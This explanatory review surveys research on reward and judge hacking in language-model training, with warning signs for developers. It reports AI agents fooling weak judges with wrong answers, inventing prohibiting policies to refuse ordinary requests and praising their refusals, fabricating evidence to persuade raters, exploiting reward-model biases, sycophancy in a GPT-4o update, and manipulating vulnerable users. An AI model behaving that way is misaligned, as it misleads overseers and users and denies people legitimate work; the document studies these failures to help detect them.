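Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, gives an example of such an answer. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The agent correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, but added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. A judge with 7 billion parameters accepted the answer.

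Training does not always exploit a judge, even a weak one. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Google's Gemma 3 12B, using a different random seed each time. In three runs, acceptance rose by 0.16 to 0.21 with no clear change in accuracy. In the other two, acceptance did not rise. A developer who ran a single pilot could easily have seen no exploitation.

### Which judges agents exploit most deeply

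Wang trained two small agents, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against eight frozen judges in 12 pairings. The agents solved the same kind of maths problem, and the judges saw only the problem and the proposed solution.

To measure how well a judge tells right from wrong, Wang used its AUC, which is the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. Wang also set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80 percent of correct answers before training, and then tracked its false-positive rate. The depth of exploitation is

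depth = (f − f₀) / (1 − f₀),

where f₀ is the false-positive rate before training and f is the rate in steps 101 to 150. A depth of 1 means that the judge ended up accepting every wrong answer. These are the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter agent, whose accuracy was 0.33 at the start:

| Judge | AUC at start | False-positive rate at start | False-positive rate, steps 101–150 | Depth | Agent's accuracy at step 150 |
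|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.09 |

Across all 12 pairings, agents exploited the more discriminating judges less deeply. The Spearman rank correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69 (95 percent interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each family, agents exploited the larger judge less deeply. Across families, size predicted depth poorly, and the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters were exploited to different depths.

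The last column shows that the ceiling can be too low a forecast. Zhou calculates it from the agent's accuracy before training, which works if accuracy stays the same. With the smallest OLMo judge, however, accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.02 while the judge came to accept nearly everything. The gap reached about 0.98, above the ceiling of 0.67 calculated from the starting accuracy.

If an agent's accuracy stays flat during training, the judge may not be the cause. When Wang rewarded the agents for correct answers instead, the larger one gained 5.4 percentage points, but the smaller one showed no detectable gain, possibly because it couldn't learn much in 150 steps.

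A developer who watches only accuracy on the agent's training samples can also wrongly conclude that the agent is improving. This accuracy rose early in 11 of the 12 pairings. In the four that Wang examined more closely, the agent's random samples had mostly become more like its single most likely answer, which was hardly more accurate than before.

### Is it the judge, or its lead over the agent?

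On another account, how far training exploits a judge depends on how much more capable the judge is than the agent. If so, a judge that was safe for one agent could become unsafe as the agent improved.

Wang chose in advance two comparisons in which this account and the judge's own quality predicted different results. In one, the judge with the larger lead over its agent should have lasted at least as long as the other judge, but its agent fooled it 3.5 times sooner. The second comparison's result was in the same direction.

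These results count against the capability-gap account, but 12 pairings can't rule it out. Wang's measure of the gap combines the judge's AUC with the agent's accuracy, and with only two agents, the measure is hard to separate from AUC alone. Only one judge was smaller than its agent, and it could solve the problems about as well as the agent could. Wang therefore never tested a judge clearly weaker than the agent it supervised, the case where a capability gap would worry developers most.

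Zhou proposes a risk score that accounts for both the judge and the agent, f₀ × (1 − a₀), where f₀ is the judge's false-positive rate before training and a₀ is the agent's accuracy before training. In Wang's first eight pairings, this score tracked depth somewhat better than AUC did. It does less well on Zhou's own results for four sizes of Qwen3. The 8-billion-parameter model has the lowest score of the four, at 0.30, but the second-largest gap after training, at 0.62. It was the strictest judge at the start, but training raised its false-positive rate from 0.44 to 0.93, so a low initial rate evidently doesn't guarantee much.

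More elaborate predictors may not help. Wang screened eight candidates on the first eight pairings, and the one selected had a correlation of 0.95 with depth. But on three new judges, it predicted depth no better than AUC did.

### When more optimisation makes the work worse

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) had already measured a related pattern in reward models. Using human verdicts to track true quality throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised agents against the smaller models. As an agent trained, its score from the smaller model kept rising, while its score from the large model rose and then fell.

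They compared two ways of optimising. In best-of-n sampling, the agent writes n answers and the reward model picks the best one, so the agent itself doesn't change. In reinforcement learning it does. Gao and colleagues measured how far each method moved the outputs from the agent's original ones, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d as its square root, the true score R followed

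best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α reflects how much the true score gains at first, and β how quickly those gains turn into losses. The true score peaks where the slope is zero, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning, and further optimisation lowers it. In the reinforcement learning runs, α was about the same for every size of reward model, while β was smaller for larger ones. An agent could therefore be optimised further against a larger reward model before its true score began to fall.

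For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers and 10 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data up to 1,000 answers, and its predictions held up to 60,000.

Penalising the agent for drifting from the original agent worked like stopping training early, and did not improve the true score at any given distance from the original. The agent's size made little difference to over-optimisation, although only two sizes were tested. The paper also warns that its curves might fail for agents able to manipulate a reward model deliberately, which the tested agents could not do.

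*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. In lecture slides on training from human feedback, Lambert describes a recurring pattern in training runs in which the reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline.

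Zhou's and Wang's agents mostly missed the useful first part of the curve. This may be because their judges accepted many wrong answers from the start, so the agents could gain reward without first getting better at maths.

### Outputs that fool a second judge

Measuring over-optimisation with a second model assumes that the agent cannot fool that model too. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a case where it could. Their trusted judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They trained smaller judges on its verdicts, then used those judges to train agents on open-ended requests. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first.

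With judges that did not reason, training followed the familiar pattern in which most agents eventually got the maximum score from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the trusted judge fell. Larger judges only delayed this. With the reasoning judges, both scores rose, which looked like a success.

Liu and colleagues then read the outputs and found that an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B had learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for an essay on the habits of successful people. The agent invented a policy that prohibited the request, then added a note praising its own refusal. They found this strategy throughout more than 100 outputs. They rewrote the trusted judge's prompt several times to warn about the strategy, but the judge still failed to detect it.

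The same agent scored 89.6 percent on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which a different model, GPT-4.1, compares answers with a baseline's. This put it ahead of Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model. A developer who treated either judge's verdicts as the truth would have calculated a small judge–truth gap, even though the agent refused to do the work.

The usual way of choosing a judge, by its agreement with a trusted judge on a fixed set of answers, would not have helped much. When Liu and colleagues measured this agreement for small judges, a 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason scored 87.8, slightly above the 85.9 of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. Yet agents trained against the two judges behaved very differently under the trusted judge. A short pilot could also have missed the problem, since the agents' scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000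 steps and then sharply.

### Which weakness an agent finds first

A judge may have dozens of weaknesses, and a developer with limited time would like to know which to fix. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, started from the fact that training can only reinforce a trick if the agent produces it and the judge accepts it. They combined the two in a measure called exposure:

exposure = N × p × f,

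where N is the number of answers in each training step, p is the share of the agent's answers that use the trick, and f is the judge's false-positive rate for it. With 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 2 percent of answers and works 60 percent of the time earns about three rewards per step. One that works 90 percent of the time but appears in only 0.3 percent of answers earns about 0.7.

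Lyu and colleagues tested the measure on 14 known tricks, which were answers with no real mathematics. Unlike Zhou's and Wang's judges, their seven judges could see the correct answer, but most still accepted some of the tricks. The 1.5-billion-parameter agent used the tricks on its own in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so they mixed examples of the tricks into its fine-tuning data in varying amounts.

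Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the trick with the highest exposure took hold first. The judge's false-positive rate alone correctly predicted the first trick in six runs, and the agent's frequency of use alone did so in two. No trick with an exposure below about 1.9 took hold in these runs.

All of the exploitation happened on hard questions. The training method, known as GRPO, has the agent answer each question several times and weights each answer by how its reward compares with the others. In a group of eight answers of which the judge accepts a share q, an accepted answer has the weight

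√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

The vulnerable judges at first accepted around 20 percent of answers on hard questions, which gives a weight of about 1.9, and around 64 percent on easy ones, which gives 0.7. A successful trick therefore had much more influence on questions where the agent seldom earned a reward. Low accuracy does damage in a second way, because it raises the maximum possible gap.

Fixing the most exposed weakness may not delay exploitation for long. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the dominant trick in two runs, another became dominant only 10 to 20 steps later than the first had. In some other runs, a trick with lower exposure overtook the dominant one because the judge accepted it more reliably.

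Exposure works only for weaknesses that someone can list and count. The answer about Randy's pictures would not have been on the list, because its only flaw was an arithmetic error. The experiment also relied on planted tricks, so the threshold of 1.9 may not apply to agents that learn tricks in other ways.

### Errors that spread to new questions

An agent may learn to exploit a judge's mistake on just one question, or much more widely. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) investigated this in 814 training runs. The agents answered short factual questions or replied "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5.

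When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the agent mostly memorised it for that question. On training questions, judges accepted their own agents' wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was only 3 points.

Mistaken rejections spread much further. Among the 750 training questions, a Llama agent correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states, but a strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the agent was asked questions outside the training set, and it replied "I don't know" for 98 percent of the capitals of former states it had known. It no longer named Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire, though it still named the capital of Kazakhstan. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the agent got 94 percent of the refused capitals right, so it still had the knowledge.

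To confirm the cause, they copied another judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. The agent refused to name 31 percent of the former capitals it had known when none of the 12 answers were rejected, 85 percent when four were, and 97 percent when all were.

The judge–truth gap does not reflect this kind of damage because its formula subtracts mistaken rejections. A judge that wrongly rejects a whole category therefore has a smaller gap than one that doesn't. Overall accuracy and refusal rates also looked normal, because the agent refused more in some categories and less in others.

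The type of answer may explain why the finding about rewarded wrong answers seems to conflict with Zhou's, whose agent fooled the judge on questions it had never seen. A false fact about one country doesn't help with questions about another, but a convincing way of laying out a calculation works on any maths problem. Yue and Vance found that form does spread, since agents rewarded for long answers gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A developer can therefore check whether each known error depends on a particular fact or on something the agent could recognise in other questions and answers.

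### Knowledge in place of search

In these experiments, the agent had to find a weakness by chance before training could reinforce it. A language model might instead have read about the weakness beforehand. To test this possibility, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). They then trained a model further on generated paper abstracts, company memos, chat logs and other documents that presented these biases as real.

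Reading the documents had little effect by itself. The model used the favoured features about as often as Claude 3.5 Haiku, an ordinary Anthropic model. Marks and colleagues then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases, filtering out examples where the other five could apply, but it began to exploit those five as well.

The model also exploited biases it had only just read about. In one test, the prompt included a news story about reward models' bias toward code blocks, along with a question about an unrelated story on solar panels. The model put an unnecessary code block in its answer.

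So rewarding the model for exploiting some biases seems to have taught it to use whatever else it believed about reward models. Such knowledge could raise p, Lyu and colleagues' term for the frequency of a trick, before the agent was ever rewarded for that trick. Measuring exposure on the agent's ordinary answers would then underestimate it as soon as the agent learned something new about its judge.

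*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B. Exploitation spread to the held-out biases after DPO on pairs of high- and low-reward answers, but not after fine-tuning on high-reward answers alone. Showing the model which answers score poorly may help exploitation spread, although this is only one comparison.

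Both experiments made the biases unusually easy to learn, because the documents described each one plainly and the researchers designed the reward to match. In real training data, information about a judge's biases is more scattered and may be wrong for the particular judge being used.

### Warning signs before training

With the untrained agent, the judge and some questions with known answers, a developer can check for these warning signs:

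- The agent gets most of the training questions wrong, which leaves room for a large gap.
- The judge has a low AUC on the agent's own answers. In Wang's pairings, every judge that started below 0.8 ended up accepting more than 90 percent of wrong answers.
- The judge's favourite answer is no better than a random one. When Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each coding problem and pick its favourite, the gap rose from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share that passed hidden tests went only from 0.27 to 0.29.
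- A known trick already earns about two or more rewards per training step, especially on hard questions.
- The judge's mistaken rejections cluster in one kind of question.
- The agent's answers change to suit the judge when the prompt describes one of the judge's biases.

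## Testing whether people are being misled

A developer can't have human evaluators judge thousands of answers again and expect consistent results, because people get tired, remember questions they have already seen and sometimes contradict their own earlier verdicts. Rising approval doesn't prove that training worked. Approval also rises when answers become more convincing without getting better, and the people who approve of those answers will have trouble noticing.

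Suppose people judge 100 answers from an agent before training and 100 afterwards. Here are two ways in which the number they accept could rise from 60 to 72:

| | Before training | After, if answers improved | After, if answers became more convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Correct answers accepted | 45 | 63 | 45 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 15 of 50 | 9 of 30 | 27 of 50 |
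| Total accepted | 60 | 72 | 72 |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 30% | 54% |

Approval is the same in the last two columns. Accuracy and the false-positive rate tell them apart.

### Designing the test

The developer needs questions with known answers, and the raters must not see those answers. The agent answers each question once before training and once after. A rater judges one of the two outputs without knowing which version of the agent produced it. The rater doesn't see that question again, because a second look would make judging easier.

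Which errors people can catch depends on how much time they have. An expert with an afternoon would find most of the bugs in a short program, but annotators rarely get that long. The time limit in a test should match the conditions in which people will make the judgments used for training.

The false-positive rate is best compared on questions that both versions of the agent got wrong. Training might teach the agent to answer the easy questions correctly, leaving only hard ones among its wrong answers. People would then accept a larger share of all its wrong answers even if the agent had become no more persuasive.

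The number of wrong answers limits how small a change the test can detect. If people accept a share f₁ of n wrong answers before training and f₂ of n afterwards, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference is about

1.96 × √(f₁(1 − f₁)/n + f₂(1 − f₂)/n).

With 100 wrong answers from each version and rates near one half, the margin is 14 percentage points. The formula treats each verdict as independent, so the true margin is usually wider when a few raters supply all the verdicts.

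It also helps to train a control agent on correctness instead of approval, as Zhou and Wang did with model judges.

### Reading questions and programs

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran a test of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, with about 150 hours of human judging. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual name for training an agent on people's preferences.

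In the reading task, the agent received a passage, averaging about 5,000 tokens, and a question about it with two possible answers. It had to choose one and argue for it. Readers without a time limit had already established the correct answers. In the programming task, the agent wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests, 34 on average.

Both agents had 7 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues trained the reading agent in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about such questions, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for the programming agent. Raters in a pilot had typically checked each program with two or three simple tests, so they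 rewarded the agent for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

The raters for the reading task were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Wen and colleagues dropped careless raters after a practice round and paid more for correct verdicts. Raters rated their confidence that an output was correct, and anything above 50 percent counted as approval.

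Training hardly changed accuracy, but it changed people's verdicts a great deal:

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Share of verdicts that were wrong | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

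On reading questions, the false-positive rate rose by 24.1 points with the task-specific reward and 23.5 with the general one. On programs, it rose by 18.3 points. Each reading question had only two possible answers, so a rater who ignored the argument and guessed at random would have accepted half of the wrong answers. People accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers the model gave after training.

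With the task-specific reward, approval rose by only 6 points, while the false-positive rate rose by 24. Since accuracy barely changed, people probably also rejected more of the correct answers. Those rejections shrink the judge–truth gap and partly hide the damage, so the false-positive rate is a better main measure.

Error rates rose for 71 and 76 percent of raters in the two reading experiments and for 90 percent in the programming one, so the result was not produced by a few gullible raters. People also didn't put in less effort. They used the full three minutes on reading questions from both versions of the agent, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained agent, 558 seconds against 540.

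Wen and colleagues also trained control agents on correctness and had people judge a subset of 160 questions. Accuracy improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less than it had with the original rewards, so training in general was not the main cause of the earlier increase.

Both the trained and untrained reading agents invented evidence or quoted it selectively, but the trained agent did so more convincingly. In a wrong answer about academic publishing, it made up statistics that a rater mentioned as a reason to agree. Its arguments were also more consistent, whereas the untrained agent sometimes started out defending one answer and ended up defending the other.

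On one programming problem, the trained agent's program passed every test that the rater wrote but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests. The untrained agent's program passed 58.3 percent of the benchmark's tests but failed the rater's first test. The trained agent's wrong programs had more tangled logic and fewer helper functions. Raters found them hard to read and relied on their own tests, which these programs were good at passing.

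Wen and colleagues tried to detect the trained agent's flawed programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, but it did little better than chance. A similar probe had detected flawed programs from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.993. An agent that can't tell its program is wrong may have no internal sign of the error to detect.

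### What the agent and its reward model could not see

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reran the reading task, intending to build on the work, and reported the results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). Their trained agents chose the same letter about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5 percent of the time.

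A possible explanation is that the code cut each passage to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the agent. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the cut passages with the originals, and it judged that 86 to 88 percent of them lacked the information needed to settle the question. The reward model scored the agent's argument with only the question and the two possible answers, and none of the passage, so it couldn't check quotations or claims about the story.

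They then gave both models the full passage. The agent now had to read longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. They also had the agent reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training (an appendix gives 36 to 70 percent). The reward also rose, so the agent was gaining reward at least partly by answering correctly.

In another run, they reintroduced the cuts but kept the newer model and the new prompting. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it did not fall as reward rose, which is how they defined reward hacking. This result is hard to reconcile with their summary, which attributes the original reward hacking entirely to the missing information. The newer model or the prompting must have mattered too. Their definition is also narrower than the question Wen and colleagues asked. If reward rises while accuracy stays near chance, the agent may still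 be learning to persuade, and nobody showed these outputs to human raters.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and their re-examination doesn't change the fact that the original raters accepted many more wrong answers from the trained agents. It does weaken the claim that standard training produces such agents, because a competent developer would try to give the agent the text it has to answer questions about.

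The 18-point rise on programs is the stronger evidence, although it comes from ten raters. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task, but they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect.

In their reply, Wen and colleagues said that popular training software often truncates texts, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may still have this problem. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long article. They accepted that the line between intended and unintended deception is debatable, but stood by their claim.

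Their reason for withholding the passage is partly sound, since three minutes is not enough to read 5,000 tokens carefully. But their own raters could at least look things up in it, and a rater's lack of time doesn't justify hiding the passage from the agent.

### When persuasion pays better than accuracy

The dispute suggests a more general lesson, which is that persuasion pays most when the truth is out of the agent's reach. In the earlier notation for accuracy (a), false negatives (m) and false positives (f),

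approval = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f.

If an agent's accuracy is a, and an evaluator rejects a share m of correct answers and accepts a share f of wrong ones, a small increase in accuracy raises approval at the rate 1 − m − f, and a small increase in f raises it at the rate 1 − a. For example, if the agent is right half the time and the evaluator accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, one more percentage point of accuracy adds 0.6 points of approval, and one more point on the false-positive rate adds 0.5. If the questions get harder, so that the agent is right 20 percent of the time and the evaluator still accepts 90 percent of correct answers but now accepts 60 percent of wrong ones, the same increases add 0.3 and 0.8 points.

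The original reading task was an extreme case. A reward model that cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones accepts both equally often, so an agent gets no extra reward for being accurate. The agent in that task could also seldom have found the correct answer. Zhou's agent, which had to answer maths problems without reasoning at length, was in a similar position and also became more convincing without becoming more accurate.

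The run with restored cuts shows that missing information doesn't always make accuracy fall, so it is only a reason to expect trouble. But it is easy to check for before training. The developer can give a careful person exactly the text that the agent will see and ask for an answer, then give another person exactly what the reward model will see and ask for a verdict. If neither does better than chance, the agent has little to gain from being right. Counting how often the agent picks each option is even easier, and would have raised suspicion here.

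### Why raters' explanations are weak evidence

Wen and colleagues' account of how people were fooled relies partly on the reasons raters gave for their verdicts. An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives some cause for caution about such reasons. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one in each pair. After four of these choices, the next page presented the rejected response as the one they had selected and asked them to justify the choice. Participants failed to object in 91 percent of the 200 swaps, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

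One pair of responses answered the question of why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose the response that mentioned the planet Venus, then saw the other one, which wrongly called Lucifer itself a planet. The participant praised this second response as specific and accurate.

This result has limits. The swap came after the choice, so it does not show that people chose badly. Only one response was on the screen, whereas many annotation tools keep both in view. In 34.5 percent of the swaps, people's written reasons still fitted the response they had originally chosen. The reasons fitted the swapped response in 21 percent and were too vague to fit either in 35.5 percent. Even so, a developer should not expect people to report that an agent has misled them. Comparing their verdicts with known answers is safer.

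People may also give unstable verdicts when no one is misleading them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often form opinions on the spot, especially about contested values. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. A developer can measure this instability by showing raters a separate set of outputs twice, with the question reworded for some of them. If raters often reverse their verdicts on these unchanged outputs, a small shift in verdicts after training is weak evidence that people are being misled.

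The usual checks on a reward model may not reveal unreliable verdicts. When Wu reversed 10 percent of the preferences used to train a small reward model, its accuracy on new pairs fell by only 0.9 points. Reversals did the most harm when the choice was close. With 30 percent of preferences reversed, the model disagreed with an uncorrupted version on 40 percent of new pairs when the reversals were in the least clear pairs, and on 23 percent when they were in the clearest.

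Model judges often reverse their choices when challenged. Wu asked language models to choose between two responses, then told them that the response they had rejected was much better and that they should reconsider. Across 13 models, the median model switched in 91.4 percent of trials.

### Training a program to steer people

The agents in the reading and programming experiments learned to mislead as a side effect. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) deliberately trained an agent to mislead, using a procedure that closely resembles RLHF. They first trained a small neural network to predict people's choices in a simple task. They then used that network to train an adversary, a program meant to steer those choices, because the training took far more trials than volunteers could provide. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people.

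In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would carry a reward, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task. Although both squares had the same number of rewards, 157 people chose the adversary's target square 70 percent of the time on average. The adversary tended to put rewards on the target when people were likely to choose it. It used up the other square's rewards when people were likely to choose the target, so they never saw many of them.

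The adversary reached 76.4 percent against the simulated people it had trained with. About three quarters of its advantage over an even split therefore carried over to real people, whom it had not trained with. A reward model also simulates people, and whatever an agent learns from exploiting one may carry over in the same way. But the quality of the simulation mattered. The adversary built for humans moved a standard learning algorithm to only 55.2 percent, so a developer who tested an agent on crude simulated raters could miss the tricks that work on people.

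Dezfouli and colleagues also found weaknesses in how people performed two other tasks. In a test of self-control, people had to press a key for a common signal and hold back for a rare one. The adversary changed only the order of the signals, without seeing anyone's responses, and raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7. In an investment game, the adversary returned money generously in the early rounds to build trust, then kept more and more for itself. The same method also produced a program that encouraged people to invest so that both players would earn similar amounts.

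These tasks are much simpler than judging an essay, and the adversary controlled the payoffs directly, which an agent writing answers cannot do. The simplicity may make people easier to mislead in some respects but harder in others, since an essay gives an agent many more ways to influence its reader.

### Images altered for machines

If an agent learns a trick that fools a model judge, the trick might also fool people. Some of the most direct evidence on this comes from images. Tiny changes to a photograph can make a neural network mistake an elephant for a clock, while people still see an elephant.

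Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, looked for a weaker effect on people. They showed participants two versions of the same picture, each altered to influence networks differently. The alterations changed pixel brightness by 2 to 16 steps on a 256-step scale. Participants had unlimited time to say which version looked more like a cat, for instance, even if the picture showed something else. In three experiments with almost 400 people each, participants chose the version the networks favoured roughly 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

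*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reaches a more sceptical conclusion, reporting that people's agreement with networks on adversarial images fell almost to chance after the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answer options. People seemed to be making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. The two results may be compatible, because asking people to choose between nearly identical versions of an image can reveal a bias too small to change what they think the image shows.

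A slight preference could still matter in training. If people prefer one version 55 percent of the time, the formula for fitting a reward model gives that version a reward about 0.2 higher, or ln(0.55/0.45), and an agent might combine many such advantages. It is unknown whether this happens with text. A developer can test a particular agent by including answers that exploit the model judge in the set that people rate.

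### An illusion that did not change the decision

Perceptual errors do not always affect people's decisions. In the experiments in *Humans are not fooled by size illusions in attractiveness judgements*, students looked at photographs of women standing in two groups of three. The middle woman in each group had a medium build and stood between either two thinner or two heavier women. Students judged her to be thinner when her neighbours were heavier, as the illusion predicts, but her neighbours' build had no detectable effect on how attractive the students found her.

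The illusion was probably strong enough to matter. It changes the apparent size of simple shapes by around 6 percent, and real differences of less than 3 percent in the middle women's body mass index affected their attractiveness. Eye tracking in a second experiment, with 96 students, showed that the students looked at the neighbours equally in both tasks, so they were not ignoring them. The researchers suggest that evolution has favoured ways of judging mates that resist such illusions. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it.

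A rater may likewise feel that a longer answer is more thorough and still correctly reject it. But raters' usual work is harder than the students' task. The students could see everything they needed to make their judgement and had a lifetime of practice, while a rater looking for a bug in an unfamiliar program has neither advantage.

### Paid annotators and users

Paid annotators have instructions, and developers can reward them for being right. Users who rate a chatbot's answers have no instructions and no reward for accuracy. The answers are also often about the users themselves, who may like flattery that would not appeal to an annotator.

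On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI said, in an explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, it is hard to say how much the ratings alone contributed.

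The tests before release could not show whether the model had improved or had just become more persuasive. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that testers' instructions focused on tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off". But OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which compare how users given different versions react, and went ahead because the results were favourable. These tests measured much the same thing as the new reward, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on them.

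OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that people come to regret, but not with errors they never discover. A more direct test would have people present the model with claims or plans that have a known flaw, and count how often it endorses them before and after training, regardless of whether people enjoyed the conversation.

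Average results can also hide harm to a minority. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al., 2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those few while behaving normally with everyone else.

A small panel could easily miss manipulation that works on only a few people. If 2 percent of people are vulnerable, a random group of 35, the number of raters in the reading experiment, has about a 49 percent chance of including none of them. A panel would need about 150 people to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one, and that person's verdicts would hardly affect the average. A developer can instead ask the same question while varying what the user reveals about their beliefs and state of mind,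 then have independent raters compare the answers.

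## Setting the acceptance threshold and weighing the cues

A developer who finds that an evaluator accepts too many wrong outputs can make it stricter, but it will then also reject more good work, which does harm too. In Yue and Vance's experiment, an agent stopped naming former capitals it knew after a judge rejected 11 of its correct answers. Birds that raise cuckoos' chicks face the same trade-off, and biologists can count how many eggs the birds lose through each mistake.

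### What it costs to reject an egg

A female common cuckoo visits a nest in the afternoon, while the host is still laying its clutch. She removes one egg and lays her own in its place in under ten seconds. Her chick hatches first and, while only hours old and still blind, pushes everything else out of the nest. The hosts then feed it for about five weeks, according to *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999).

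Cuckoo eggs seem to evolve to resemble a host's eggs in response to the host rejecting eggs that look wrong. Many hosts do this, and the cuckoos that use them have evolved matching eggs. The dunnock doesn't reject any eggs, and the cuckoos that specialise in it lay pale brown, spotted eggs among its plain blue ones.

Once the copy is good, a host that tries to remove it may remove the wrong egg. Davies worked out what this means for the reed warbler, which makes that mistake in about 30 percent of attempts. The figures are the average number of the warbler's own eggs that survive:

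| | No cuckoo egg in the nest | Cuckoo egg in the nest |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every egg | 4 | 0 |
| Try to reject | 3.6 | 1.75 |

With a cuckoo egg present, a mistake loses everything, and even a correct rejection tends to crack some of the warbler's own eggs. With no cuckoo egg present, a mistake costs the warbler 1.2 eggs on average. If cuckoos lay in a share q of nests, trying to reject pays when

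3.6(1 − q) + 1.75q > 4(1 − q),

which means when q is above 0.4/2.15, or about 19 percent.

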